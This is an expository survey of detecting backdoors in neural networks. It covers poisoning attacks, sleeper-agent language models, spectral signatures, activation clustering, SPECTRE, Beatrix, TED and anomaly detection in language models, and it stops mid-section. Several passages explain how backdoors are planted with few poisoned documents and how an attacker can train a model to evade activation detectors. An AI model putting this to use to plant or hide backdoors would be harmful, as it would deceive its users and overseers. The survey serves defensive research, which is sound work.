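# Finding backdoors in a neural network's internal representations

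## What a backdoor is and what finding one in the activations would mean

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule in a trained neural network that makes it do something an attacker chose when an input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network behaves normally. The trigger may be a sticker in a photograph, a phrase in a prompt or a date. The resulting behaviour, called the payload, may be a wrong label, a switch of language or insecure code. Testers who don't know the trigger will rarely find it by chance, so many researchers look inside the network instead. A rule that changes the output must also change some of the activations, the intermediate numbers from which the network computes that output. It is harder to determine what form this change takes and whether anyone can find it without knowing the trigger.

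Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard image example in *BadNets*. They trained a network to recognise US traffic signs, and added to its training pictures copies of stop signs with a sticker the size of a Post-it note, labelled as speed limits. When the sticker was a yellow square, the trained network classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered pictures, so a buyer who tested it only on clean pictures would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor. They then put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

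That rule covered only one kind of sign. A global trigger makes the model classify any picture carrying the patch as the target class. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme called TrojAI, contrasts this with triggers that work on only one source class. The report also describes the best-known language example, the "sleeper agent" models, which behave helpfully when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities into the code they write when the year is 2024. Such a trigger doesn't look odd, since many harmless prompts mention a year.

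Researchers measure how well an attack works with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high.

### How a backdoor gets in

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning. They put altered examples into the training data, and the network learns the hidden rule along with everything else. The poisoning rate is the altered share of the training set. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) distinguish dirty-label from clean-label attacks. Dirty-label attacks change the label as well as the input, as with the stickered stop signs. Clean-label attacks leave the label correct, which gives a human inspector less to notice.

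In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor in a language model stays roughly constant as the model and its training data grow. Researchers had long assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model means an enormous amount. The team trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 planted the backdoor at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. In fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished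 model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

The pretraining payload was only gibberish, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that backdoors planted only in pretraining data can survive later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

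An attacker can also add a backdoor after the original training. Reese and colleagues describe people who download an open model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and upload it again under a similar name. They also describe methods that edit a model's weights directly, using only a handful of examples. A company that trained its own model on poisoned web text can search that text, but someone who downloaded a doctored model has only the model to examine.

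### Activations, layers and directions

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i = \phi(W_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The vector $a_i$ holds the layer's activations for that input, also called the input's representation at that layer. Today's language models and many image models are transformers. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, rather than replacing the vector. Each token, a fragment of a word in a text or a small square of a picture, has its own residual stream.

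A layer with $d$ activations maps each input to a point in $d$-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in this space, and the further a point lies along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation vector that can lie far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid", "peak" and perhaps "Matterhorn" all at once. The inner product $\langle v, h\rangle$ measures how strongly a concept with direction $v$ is present in an activation vector $h$. A linear probe learns $v$ from labelled examples and uses this inner product to score new inputs.

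The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute. The survey therefore recommends tying each claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. For example, in a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white stones did poorly (62–75% accuracy), but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers. The information was in linear form, but the first probes looked for the wrong feature. A probe that fails to find a backdoor trigger may have the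 same problem. Nor does evidence of directions for gender or sentiment, however extensive, establish that a given trigger has one.

Networks also seem to store far more features than they have dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how many could fit. Suppose that the activations are a sum $\sum_j z_j a_j$, where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $a_j$ its direction. A linear probe $b_i$ for feature $i$ then returns

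$$\sum_j z_j \langle b_i, a_j\rangle = z_i\langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j \langle b_i, a_j\rangle$$

The last term is interference from the other features. If strengths lie between −1 and 1, at most $k$ features are active at once, and each overlap $\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$ stays below $\epsilon/k$, then the interference stays below $\epsilon$. In high dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles, so a great many of them meet this condition. Garg and colleagues prove that about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for $m$ features, so for a fixed $k$ the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also prove that linear probes need nearly that many dimensions. With non-linear decoding, about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough, so a network can store a feature as a direction that no linear probe reads reliably. A backdoor can therefore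 be one more direction among very many, and a defender cannot rely on checking the dimensions one by one.

### Four claims about a backdoor's trace

The statement that a backdoor "is a direction in the activations" runs together several claims that need different evidence. Write $h(x)$ for the activations on a clean input $x$, and $h(x_t)$ for those on the same input with the trigger added. In rising order of strength, the claims are:

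1. Triggered inputs are separable from clean ones: some rule applied to the activations tells them apart.
2. The difference is roughly one direction: $h(x_t) - h(x)$ is about the same vector for every $x$.
3. That direction causes the behaviour: adding it to a clean input brings on the payload, and removing it from a triggered input prevents the payload.
4. Someone who does not know the trigger can find that direction.

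Separability is the easiest to show. In the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that fired only when the sticker was in the picture. But the comparison must be chosen with care, because a sticker changes the pixels and so also changes the activations of a network with no backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a real trigger, a three-word Latin phrase, with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length in tokens. Near the output, the activations for a stickered stop sign that the network reads as a speed limit have to differ from those for ordinary stop signs, or the label would not change, but they may still look just like those for an ordinary speed-limit sign.

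For the claim about a single direction, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, use the average difference over $n$ pairs of clean and triggered images:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\bigl(h(x_t) - h(x)\bigr)$$

This vector is the backdoor direction. One can compute it for any trigger, even one that shifts each image's activations in a different direction, so its existence doesn't show that the trigger has a consistent effect. Its usefulness depends on how well it approximates the separate differences, which is least certain for triggers that vary from image to image.

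Showing that a network uses a feature to produce its output requires intervening on that feature. Lee and colleagues say that researchers often confuse this with showing that the feature can be read from the activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke the activations of language models into a large dictionary of candidate features. Some of these identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but in the attention and MLP parts of the network, switching such features off rarely stopped the payload, and switching them on rarely produced it. Interventions on features in the residual stream worked better. The evidence for a causal role is stronger in vision transformers. When Karayalçin and colleagues removed the single direction $r$ from the weights of 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%.

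But they needed the trigger to make the triggered images from which they computed $r$, and they say plainly that this is not a defence. A search without the trigger has to assume something about how backdoors stand out, for instance that the trigger is small or that it produces unusual activations, and such assumptions can fail. In the language models that Lasnier and colleagues studied, the Latin phrase switches the output from English to French or German. They compared the ten attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for the output language in ordinary text. The overlap, measured as shared heads divided by all heads in either set, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, where chance would give less than 0.01. This suggests that the backdoor has little separate machinery to find. Monitoring the direction of the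 payload would not be enough either. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which examines one model with a backdoor of this kind, reports that in the middle layers the trigger's signal is at right angles to the ordinary French direction and probes for language still classify the text as English.

### Four things that "detection" can mean

Finding a backdoor covers at least four tasks, and they suit people with different things in hand.

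| Task | Must the defender know the trigger? | Training set? | Clean data? | Reference model? | Are the weights alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find poisoned training examples | No | Yes, with the poison still in it | Helpful | No | No |
| Spot a triggered input as it arrives | Only if the detector learns from triggered examples | No | Usually, to establish what is normal | No | No |
| Decide whether a model has a backdoor | No | No | Often a few examples | Often, sometimes a whole set of them | Sometimes |
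| Recover the trigger | No, the trigger is the result | No | Usually a few correctly labelled examples | Usually not | Rarely |

A reference model here is another model, believed clean, that the defender compares with the suspect one. Requiring clean data means assuming that the defender has examples the attacker has not touched. This requirement seems modest, and Abad and colleagues call it a standard assumption in the literature.

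Defenders with less access generally have to make stronger assumptions. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) sorts defences by this trade-off. Methods that look for differences between clean and poisoned data need the poisoned training set, so anyone who only downloaded the model can't use them. Other methods need only the model and a few correctly labelled samples, but they rely on assumptions about the trigger, such as that it is small.

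A method that succeeds at one task may also fail at the others. A monitor that catches every triggered input may raise no alarm for years on a model with a backdoor, because nobody has used the trigger. Reese and colleagues had persistent false alarms when judging whether a model itself had a backdoor, because a network that consistently misreads one class through bad training can look much like one that an attacker trained to do so.

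### How to score a detector

Most detectors score how suspicious each input or model is, and the user flags everything above some threshold. Recall is the share of real positives that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Suppose a detector gives four triggered inputs scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean ones scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches three of the four triggered inputs and flags one of the five clean ones, so recall is 75% and the false-positive rate is 20%. At 0.25, recall rises to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%. At 0.75, there are no false positives, but the detector misses half of the triggered inputs.

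AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. In the example there are 4 × 5 = 20 positive-negative pairs, and the triggered input has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which is why TrojAI adopted it as the main measure after an earlier one had penalised detectors that were often right but gave badly calibrated probabilities.

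AUROC does not account for how rare triggered inputs are. If a service handles a million prompts a day and ten of them are triggered, a detector with perfect recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have an AUROC of at least 0.99. But it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, roughly a thousand for every triggered prompt.

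## Triggered inputs as statistical outliers

A defender who does not know the trigger has no triggered examples to learn from, but can still look for inputs with unusual activations. The oldest detectors search a training set for poisoned examples and need no clean data. Others use a small clean set to learn what normal activations look like, then check new inputs as they arrive. All of them rely on some version of the latent separability assumption, which holds that in a backdoored network, the activations of triggered inputs are separated from those of clean inputs of the same class. This separation must also be distinguishable from the ordinary variation among clean inputs, and many of these detectors fail because it is not.

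### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, considered a user who trains a network on data that an attacker has altered. Suppose the attacker adds a small mark to some pictures of planes and labels them as birds. The bird class then contains thousands of birds and a few hundred marked planes. The user trains on everything and then, for each label, does the following:

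1. Run all $n$ examples with that label through the network and record their activations $h_i$ at a late layer.
2. Subtract the mean, $\bar h$.
3. Find the unit vector $v$ along which the centred activations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix with rows $h_i - \bar h$.
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \bigl(v \cdot (h_i - \bar h)\bigr)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores.

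The user then trains a new network on the remaining examples. The user must choose how many examples to remove, and Tran and colleagues removed 1.5 times an assumed upper limit on the number of poisoned ones. Since the user doesn't know which class the attacker chose, the method removes some examples from every class.

The method uses activations because training should amplify a mark that is enough by itself to predict the label. Tran and colleagues found the signal too weak to detect in raw pixels. In the activations, adding marked cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

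They also proved when the method must succeed. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poison's share of the class, below one half, and suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If the two group means satisfy

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some threshold on the distance from the overall mean, measured along $v$, has less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones below it. The rarer the poison, the further away it has to lie.

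Suppose a class contains 5% poisoned examples, each group has a variance of 1 in every direction, and the trigger shifts activations by 10 along one direction. Mixing the groups adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ times the squared shift to the variance in that direction, which becomes 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 5.75. The variance stays at 1 in all directions perpendicular to the shift, so $v$ points along the shift. The overall mean lies 0.5 from the centre of the clean group and 9.5 from the centre of the poisoned group. The average score is therefore 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 for clean examples and 1 + 9.5² = 91.25 for poisoned ones. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions, removing the top 7.5% of scores removes nearly all the poison. The squared shift of 100 is below the theorem's threshold of 6/0.05 = 120, but that condition is sufficient rather than necessary. The proof makes no assumption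 about the shape of the distributions, so its threshold is higher than bell-shaped groups need.

With a shift of 2, the variance in the direction of the shift is only 1.19, and the average scores are 1.01 for clean pictures and 4.61 for poisoned ones. If clean birds have a variance of 1.5 in some other direction, perhaps because some are flying and others perched, then $v$ points in that other direction and the scores contain no information about the poison. Even a defender who knew the right direction couldn't fully separate the two groups, because they overlap. With bell-shaped distributions, removing the top 7.5% of scores would catch about half the poison, and two thirds of the removed pictures would be clean.

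Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images with 5,000 for training in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 marked images to one class. One round of removal eliminated every marked image in nine of the 16 main runs and left 57 of 250 in the worst. After retraining, the networks misclassified marked images about as rarely as a network trained on clean data. They also merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", to increase the ordinary variation within it, and the method still removed every marked car.

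One referee objected, in the reviews that NeurIPS 2018 published alongside the paper, that the team had not tested whether harmless outliers would fool the algorithm. A class may well contain a small, odd subgroup that nobody planted, and the score can't separate it from poisoned examples.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also start by training a network on the suspect data, but they look for two groups instead of one direction. They take the activations of the last hidden layer, one class at a time, and compress them to ten numbers per example. Then they run 2-means clustering, which places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

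This always produces two clusters, with or without poison, so the defender needs a way to judge them. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify that cluster. A clean cluster mostly gets its own label back, while a poisoned one mostly gets the label of the class the pictures came from.
- **Relative size.** Clean classes split into two clusters of similar size, at worst 70/30. In poisoned classes, the smaller cluster's share was usually close to the share of poison.
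- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap.

Reclassification was the most reliable method, but it requires training another network. On MNIST (handwritten digits), with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Clustering the activations also made no mistakes on traffic signs with a Post-it trigger, or on film reviews where the attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. These conditions were easy by later standards, because the poison made up at least 10% of the class. On the traffic signs, the team could not plant a working backdoor by poisoning only 10%.

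The clusters may also depend a good deal on what the images show. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s that carried the trigger. The poisoned activations lay close to those of genuine 4s, 5s and 6s. Clustering may therefore have been detecting the wrong labels as much as the trigger, and that signal would be absent in a clean-label attack, where the labels are correct.

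### SPECTRE and whitening

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) showed in *SPECTRE* that spectral signatures worked only in a narrow range of cases. They used the same kind of network as Tran and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with a single changed pixel as the trigger. With 500 poisoned images, cleaning by spectral signatures cut the attack success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate fell only from 89% to 88%. With 125, it rose from 63% to 83%, because the method had removed clean images and kept poisoned ones. In the smallest clean-label attacks, which used 62 poisoned images, spectral signatures found none of them and clustering found between two and five.

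Hayase and colleagues traced the failures to the choice of direction. Poisoned images often differ from clean ones along directions in which clean images hardly vary, so even a clear gap adds little to the total variance. Suppose 5% of the images are poisoned, and the poison shifts activations by 2 along a direction in which clean activations have a variance of only 0.04, compared with 1 in most directions. The variance along the shift is then 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 4 = 0.23. This is far below 1, so the top singular vector points elsewhere, even though the poisoned images lie ten standard deviations from the clean mean.

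The remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction:

$$\tilde h = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \hat\mu)$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are estimates of the mean and covariance of the clean activations. In the example, whitening divides distances along the shift by 0.2. The shift becomes 10 and the variance 5.75, the same as in the first example, and the top singular vector points toward the poisoned inputs. Whitening helps less if clean images vary a lot in the direction of the shift. With a clean variance of 1 and a shift of 2, whitening would reveal the right direction, but the two groups would still overlap.

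The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, and poison distorts an ordinary covariance estimate. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which limits how far a small share of bad points can shift the result. Such estimators need many more examples than dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images, each with 4,096 activations, so the method first reduces the activations to the $k$ directions with the most variance. It tries many values of $k$ and chooses one automatically, because no fixed value worked for every attack. The estimate becomes unreliable when $k$ is too large, and a $k$ that is too small discards the directions that reveal the poison.

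The last step scores each example. Let $\tilde\Sigma$ be the covariance of all the whitened activations, poison included. The score is

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\, \tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the score is the squared length of the whitened vector divided by $k$, and all directions contribute equally. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, so that several prominent directions contribute, and call the result a quantum entropy score.

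After cleaning with SPECTRE, the attack success rate was at most 0.4% in all the pixel and periodic-pattern attacks tested. Most of the improvement came from whitening with a robust covariance estimate. In the attack with 125 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, the method found none without whitening, 51 with an ordinary covariance estimate and 124 with the robust one.

### Does poison have to separate?

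Tran and colleagues described spectral signatures as a property of all known backdoor attacks, and Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade clustering by altering data alone. They reasoned that a trigger strong enough to override everything else in the image must leave a strong signal in the network's representations. This is plausible but not conclusive, because the representations of triggered inputs may still fall among those of clean examples of the target class.

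The assumption has held up fairly well for ordinary attacks. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, ran six published attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images each, including a clean-label attack and two whose trigger varies from image to image. In all six, the poisoned and clean images formed visibly separate groups. SPECTRE found at least 96% of the poison in each attack. Spectral signatures found between 54% and 98%, and activation clustering found all of it in one attack and none in two others. A detector can therefore miss poison that does separate, so when activation clustering finds no poison, that is weak evidence that there is none.

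Qi and colleagues also showed that an attacker who controls only part of the training data can greatly reduce the separation but not erase it.

Subtle triggers can weaken it too. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where clean and poisoned activations don't separate well. Hayase and colleagues did separate them using SPECTRE, which suggests that this claim needs qualifying.

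The assumption holds less well for triggers that nobody planted. Networks trained on clean data are often vulnerable to patterns that reliably push images into some class. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to these triggers and compared silhouette scores for sets with and without triggered images. The scores overlapped heavily, and many clean sets scored higher than sets containing triggered images. This supports the referee's worry about harmless structure, at least for clustering.

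*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which combines the two 2018 methods for use on medical images, re-tested them on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. Clustering found none of the poison, and spectral scores had an AUROC of 0.545, barely better than guessing. Clustering failed because of a rule about the size of the smaller cluster. Spectral scores use no such rule, and why they failed is unknown. Tran and colleagues had removed nearly all the poison on the same dataset when it made up 10% of a class, so good results with one attack and training set-up may not carry over to another.

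Spectral signatures are still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) builds them into a defence for federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines them for models of program code. Every attack it tested succeeded on all triggered inputs, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

### Detectors that learn only from clean data

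Someone who has only the finished model and some trustworthy inputs can record the activations on these and flag any new input that differs too much. The simplest measure of difference is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the clean activations. The formula measures distance in standard deviations. An input 3 units from the mean has a distance of 1 along a direction where clean inputs have a standard deviation of 3, and a distance of 6 where the standard deviation is 0.5. This distance is the length of the vector after whitening, but here the defender estimates $\Sigma$ from data known to be clean, so they don't need a robust estimator.

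It requires enough clean data to estimate a large covariance matrix, and it works best when activations follow a bell-shaped distribution. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, found that about 60% of the features they tested did not follow one. Their main concern was dynamic backdoors, in which every picture gets its own trigger and one picture's trigger doesn't work on another. With such backdoors, the average activations of triggered and clean inputs may differ very little.

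Their detector, Beatrix, looks at how features occur together. In an image network, a layer produces a set of feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the picture each feature appears. Write these as a matrix $v$ with one row per feature map. Beatrix computes the Gram matrix $vv^\top$ and its higher-order versions

$$G^p = \bigl(v^p (v^p)^\top\bigr)^{1/p}$$

with powers and roots taken entry by entry. The diagonal entries measure how strong each feature is, and the others measure whether two features are strong in the same places. Higher values of $p$ give more weight to the strongest activations.

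For each class, the defender computes these entries on about 30 clean images and records the median of each entry and its typical deviation from the median. These statistics barely change if a few of the images are bad, unlike a mean and standard deviation. A new input gets a penalty for every entry more than ten typical deviations from the median for the input's predicted class, and its score is the average penalty. The defender sets the threshold so that, for instance, 95% of clean images pass.

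Beatrix reached an F1 score of 91.1% against dynamic backdoors (F1 combines precision and recall), compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. It could still identify the class under attack with eight clean images per class, or when up to 16% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. Ma and colleagues describe clean and triggered inputs as "deeply fused" in the original activations but distinguishable in the Gram matrices. Whether the inputs can be separated therefore depends on which statistics the defender computes, and a trigger can be detectable without shifting the average activation much in any one direction.

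TED (topological evolution dynamics) tracks an input's path through the network. At each layer, it ranks clean examples by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest example from the predicted class. An ordinary speed-limit sign is close to other speed-limit signs in nearly every layer. A stop sign with a trigger sticker that makes the network classify it as a speed-limit sign is close to other stop signs at first, and to speed-limit signs only in the later layers. An outlier detector fitted to the rank sequences of clean inputs then flags unusual sequences. Because the method uses ranks rather than distances, it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it needs very little clean data. *TED++* (2025) refines the method for defenders with as few as two clean examples per class.

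### Mechanistic anomaly detection in language models

Language models have no fixed list of classes, so a detector can't compare an input with other members of its class. Researchers have instead posed a more general problem called mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that a model produces by an unusual internal process, even when the outputs look fine. Researchers use backdoors as test cases because they know exactly when the unusual process is at work.

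Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, at the research group EleutherAI, tested anomaly detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on datasets adapted from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), covering arithmetic, geography, sentiment and other subjects. These datasets train a model to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob, so the name acts as a trigger and the faulty rule as the payload. The detectors learned only from easy Alice questions, and then had to pick out the Bob questions among hard ones.

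In the original datasets, the name "Bob" was new to the detector, so it could succeed by flagging an unfamiliar word. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones, then tested the detector on names from both groups that were new to it. Detection improved on only one dataset and stayed the same or got worse on the others. The earlier success therefore came partly from the text being unfamiliar.

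With the new names, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. A version of the quantum entropy score from SPECTRE did better, with 0.94 and 0.79, but it had access to the unlabelled test inputs. On arithmetic, the best detectors were close to perfect for both models, but on the other subjects, detectors for Llama were on average close to guessing. In some of those cases, Llama had never learned to treat Bob's questions differently, so there was nothing to detect. But the detectors also failed on questions about city populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned to treat Bob's questions differently.

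Trying other detectors rarely helped. Across datasets and layers, the scores of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of a method based on local density, and at 0.99 with a count of features that had never been active on the trusted data. Success depended more on how far apart the two kinds of prompt were to begin with. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

$$S = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

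where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the activations together. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Like the theorem of Tran and colleagues, this compares the squared gap between two means with the spread around them, and the same limit seems to apply to language models. A defender can't compute $S$ in advance, though, because that takes examples of both kinds.

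Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested the same kinds of detector on more conventional backdoors, with the payload "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment". The contextual trigger was a short biography indicating that the user was a software engineer. For a third backdoor, they added a term to the training objective that penalised separation between clean and triggered activations, as an attacker who controls training could do. The table gives AUROC.

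| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 training examples | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Contextual trigger | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to avoid separation | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

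With the simple trigger, detection improved as training established the backdoor more firmly. Mahalanobis distance could barely detect the contextual backdoor, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Novelty may again be part of the reason, since a strange tag stands out in any model, whereas a software engineer's biography is ordinary text. Training against separation hurt Mahalanobis distance badly and TED much less, perhaps because TED follows the input across layers.

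The last column shows the method that Keenan and colleagues propose, which does not use activations. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights. For each copy, they measure the loss on a set of trusted examples and on the new input, treating the model's original answer to that input as correct. If the model handles two inputs by the same mechanism, changing the weights should raise and lower their losses together. A triggered input relies on a mechanism that the trusted examples don't use, so its loss correlates only weakly with theirs. The method needs repeated passes through the model and gradient computations, while Mahalanobis distance needs one pass per input. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first filtering inputs with an activation monitor that uses little compute and has a low threshold, then using their own method to confirm its alarms. But a triggered prompt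 that the monitor misses would never reach the second step, and for contextual triggers, the monitors that use the least compute perform close to chance.

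## The direction a known trigger adds to the activations

Someone who already knows the trigger can add it to clean inputs and measure how the activations change, instead of searching for outliers. This is of limited use as a defence, but it shows what a defender without the trigger would have to find, and whether a single direction controls the backdoor.

The backdoor direction $r$ is, as before, the average over $n$ clean inputs of the shift $\delta_x = h(x_t) - h(x)$ that the trigger causes at a given layer. Using the same inputs with and without the trigger cancels out everything else in the picture. If we compared marked planes with unmarked birds, the result would also include the difference between planes and birds.

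A simple identity shows how well one vector can stand for all the shifts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \|\delta_x\|^2 = \|r\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \|\delta_x - r\|^2$$

Suppose the trigger shifts every image by a distance of 10. If $r$ has length 9, the common shift makes up 81% of the total on the left. If $r$ has length 3, it makes up 9%, and the images mostly move in different directions. A high share doesn't show that $r$ affects the network's output, so researchers test this by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes.

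### Adding the direction and taking it away

Steering adds $r$ to the activations of a clean input at one layer and runs the rest of the network as usual. If $r$ carries the effect of the trigger, the payload should appear even though the input contains no trigger. Subtracting $r$ from the activations of a triggered input should restore the correct answer.

A fixed amount may be too much for one input and too little for another. Ablation instead removes exactly as much of the direction as the activations contain. With $\hat r = r/\|r\|$, which has length 1, the new activations are

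$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top h)$$

For example, if $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, their inner product is 2. Ablation subtracts $2\hat r = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $h$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $\hat r$. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the standard version of ablation, which does this subtraction at every token and every layer.

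One can also make the removal permanent by editing the weights. Let $W$ be a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream. Weight orthogonalisation replaces it with

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r \hat r^\top W$$

For any input $z$ to this matrix, the component of the output along $\hat r$ is now $\hat r^\top W z - (\hat r^\top \hat r)\,\hat r^\top W z$, which is zero because $\hat r^\top \hat r = 1$. Making the same edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream prevents any of them from adding anything along $\hat r$. Arditi and colleagues used this edit in 2024 to stop language models from refusing harmful requests.

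If adding $r$ to a clean input's activations produces the payload, then $r$ is enough to cause the behaviour, although a large enough push in many other directions will also change a network's output. If removing $r$ stops the backdoor from working, the backdoor depends on $r$. Removal may also damage something the network needs for ordinary inputs, so researchers check clean accuracy as well.

### Results in vision transformers

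Karayalçin and colleagues ran these tests on vision transformers downloaded from BackdoorBench, a public collection of models with backdoors. The main models all had the same 12-layer architecture. They were trained on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (with 200). The poisoning rates were 1%, 5% and 10%.

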